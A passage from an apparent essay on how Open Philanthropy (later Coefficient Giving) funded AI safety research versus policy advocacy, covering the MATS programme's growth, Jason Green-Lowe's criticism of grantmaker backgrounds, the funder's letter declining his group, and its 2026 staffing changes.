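Meanwhile, many more people wanted to work on AI safety. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a student project that became ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, a training programme whose first class had five fellows. By early 2026, according to Coefficient Giving, the programme ran several classes a year of about 100 people each and accepted 4 to 7 per cent of applicants. The funder's grants for technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, through more than 200 grants.

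This is fairly good evidence that public argument about regulation did not drive most researchers away from safety work. But the field was much stronger by then than in 2016, when it depended on a small number of people and a few prominent opponents might have done much more damage. The events after 2023 therefore weaken the case for continuing to avoid advocacy more than they weaken the original case.

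### The complaint that advocates were still short of money

Some campaigners thought the funder had changed too little. One of the most persistent was Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, a group that lobbied Congress for AI safety laws. About once a quarter, its staff met with most of the congressional aides responsible for AI. In 2025 Green-Lowe estimated that US AI governance had three researchers for every advocate, and argued that the ratio should be reversed. The field already had about a dozen good ideas, he wrote, but nobody to turn them into bills and fight for them.

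Green-Lowe blamed this partly on the people who chose the grants. He looked up the backgrounds of AI safety staff at five funders, including Open Philanthropy, and found nobody who had made grants at a traditional foundation. By his count, people with an academic style of thinking outnumbered political advocates four to one. He thought such grantmakers would naturally prefer research, and that nothing would correct this bias without a written scoring system.

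He had a personal stake in the dispute because Open Philanthropy had refused to fund his group. In its letter, the funder praised the group's policy ideas and contact with officials, but expressed doubts about its "political aptitudes" and lobbying record. The funder said 501(c)(4) groups had to meet an especially high standard because their less favourable tax treatment and greater political sensitivity made donors scarce. It also said several other groups were doing good work and there was not enough money for all of them.

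The letter supports part of Green-Lowe's complaint, because the funder itself said that capable advocates were competing for too little money. But it does not show that staff refused to pay for advocacy, since they had also funded Americans for Responsible Innovation. They may have preferred other advocates.

Green-Lowe proposed a scoring system like those he had used to assess services for homeless people, in which applicants earn points for results such as finding clients a home. One grantmaker told him that advocates would arrange worthless meetings to raise their scores. Green-Lowe answered that a funder could score the quality of the meetings too. A written system would make decisions more consistent and easier to challenge. But it would not show whether meetings with congressional aides reduce the risk of a catastrophe, and Green-Lowe acknowledged that AI grantmakers get very little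 feedback on this.

Open Philanthropy's record in other areas weakens the criticism about experience. Its early housing grants helped build a successful movement, and they came from Berger, who had learned grantmaking inside GiveWell and Open Philanthropy. Chloe Cockburn came to the criminal justice programme from an advocacy organisation. Her example suggests that the AI teams may have lacked campaigners more than they lacked people from traditional foundations.

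*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a May 2026 appeal by the funder's AI staff, said dozens of donors hoped to give tens of billions of dollars over several years but had too few people to choose the recipients. In the comments, a staff member said general grantmaking jobs were often suitable for recent graduates, and another commenter pointed out that all the examples given had studied at Harvard or Oxford. Recent graduates may well judge research proposals capably, but they are unlikely to have run a campaign.

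### What Muehlhauser said the funder would support

Around the end of 2024, before Green-Lowe's complaint, Muehlhauser said that most of the funder's AI money had gone to developing talent and producing knowledge, because staff were still unsure which risks were greatest and what would reduce them. He said staff spent almost no time promoting particular policies themselves, but funded people who developed, debated and advocated policies, sometimes on opposite sides of the same question.

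He also rejected the idea that the funder was protecting AI companies. He thought their safety precautions were inadequate and that the companies needed substantial regulation. He said grantees regularly proposed rules that almost all the leading companies opposed, and he wished grantees would criticise the companies more often. These statements were much bolder than anything staff had published about regulation before 2023.

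However, Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of conservative AI advocacy. He said his team recommended such projects to other donors, and that good proposals were scarcer than money. A critic replied that those donors turned down most recommendations, and that people would not start conservative groups if they knew the largest funder was unlikely to support them. Both could be right, because a shortage of money one year can cause a shortage of proposals the next.

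The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, may be an example. Open Philanthropy's *Foundation for American Innovation Exit Grant* records a final grant of $423,500, following earlier support in June 2023, but gives no reason for ending the funding. In this respect, AI grantmakers had less freedom than their colleagues in criminal justice, where the funder had paid for outreach to conservatives.

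The early housing and criminal justice programmes were also more patient with campaigners than the AI programme was. California YIMBY kept its funding through two defeats, and Cockburn let groups choose which laws to campaign for. The 2024 AI request for proposals set a higher standard for general support than for specific projects and discouraged new organisations with broad aims, which would have counted against a group like California YIMBY when it began.

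Much of this had changed by 2026. In July Caleb Watney, who had helped found and run the Institute for Progress, a think tank, took over US AI policy from Muehlhauser. According to Coefficient Giving, Watney wanted "well-vetted ideas on the shelf" and people ready to debate them, which still sounds like think-tank language. But in *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy*, Coefficient Giving sought staff who could build cross-party coalitions that would survive a change of government. In another appeal, *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, it listed policy advocacy in neglected countries among the work it wanted to start.

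Each of the new grantmakers could expect to give away tens of millions of dollars a year, whereas Cockburn had started with a budget of at least $5 million. A typical AI grant now needed approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it.
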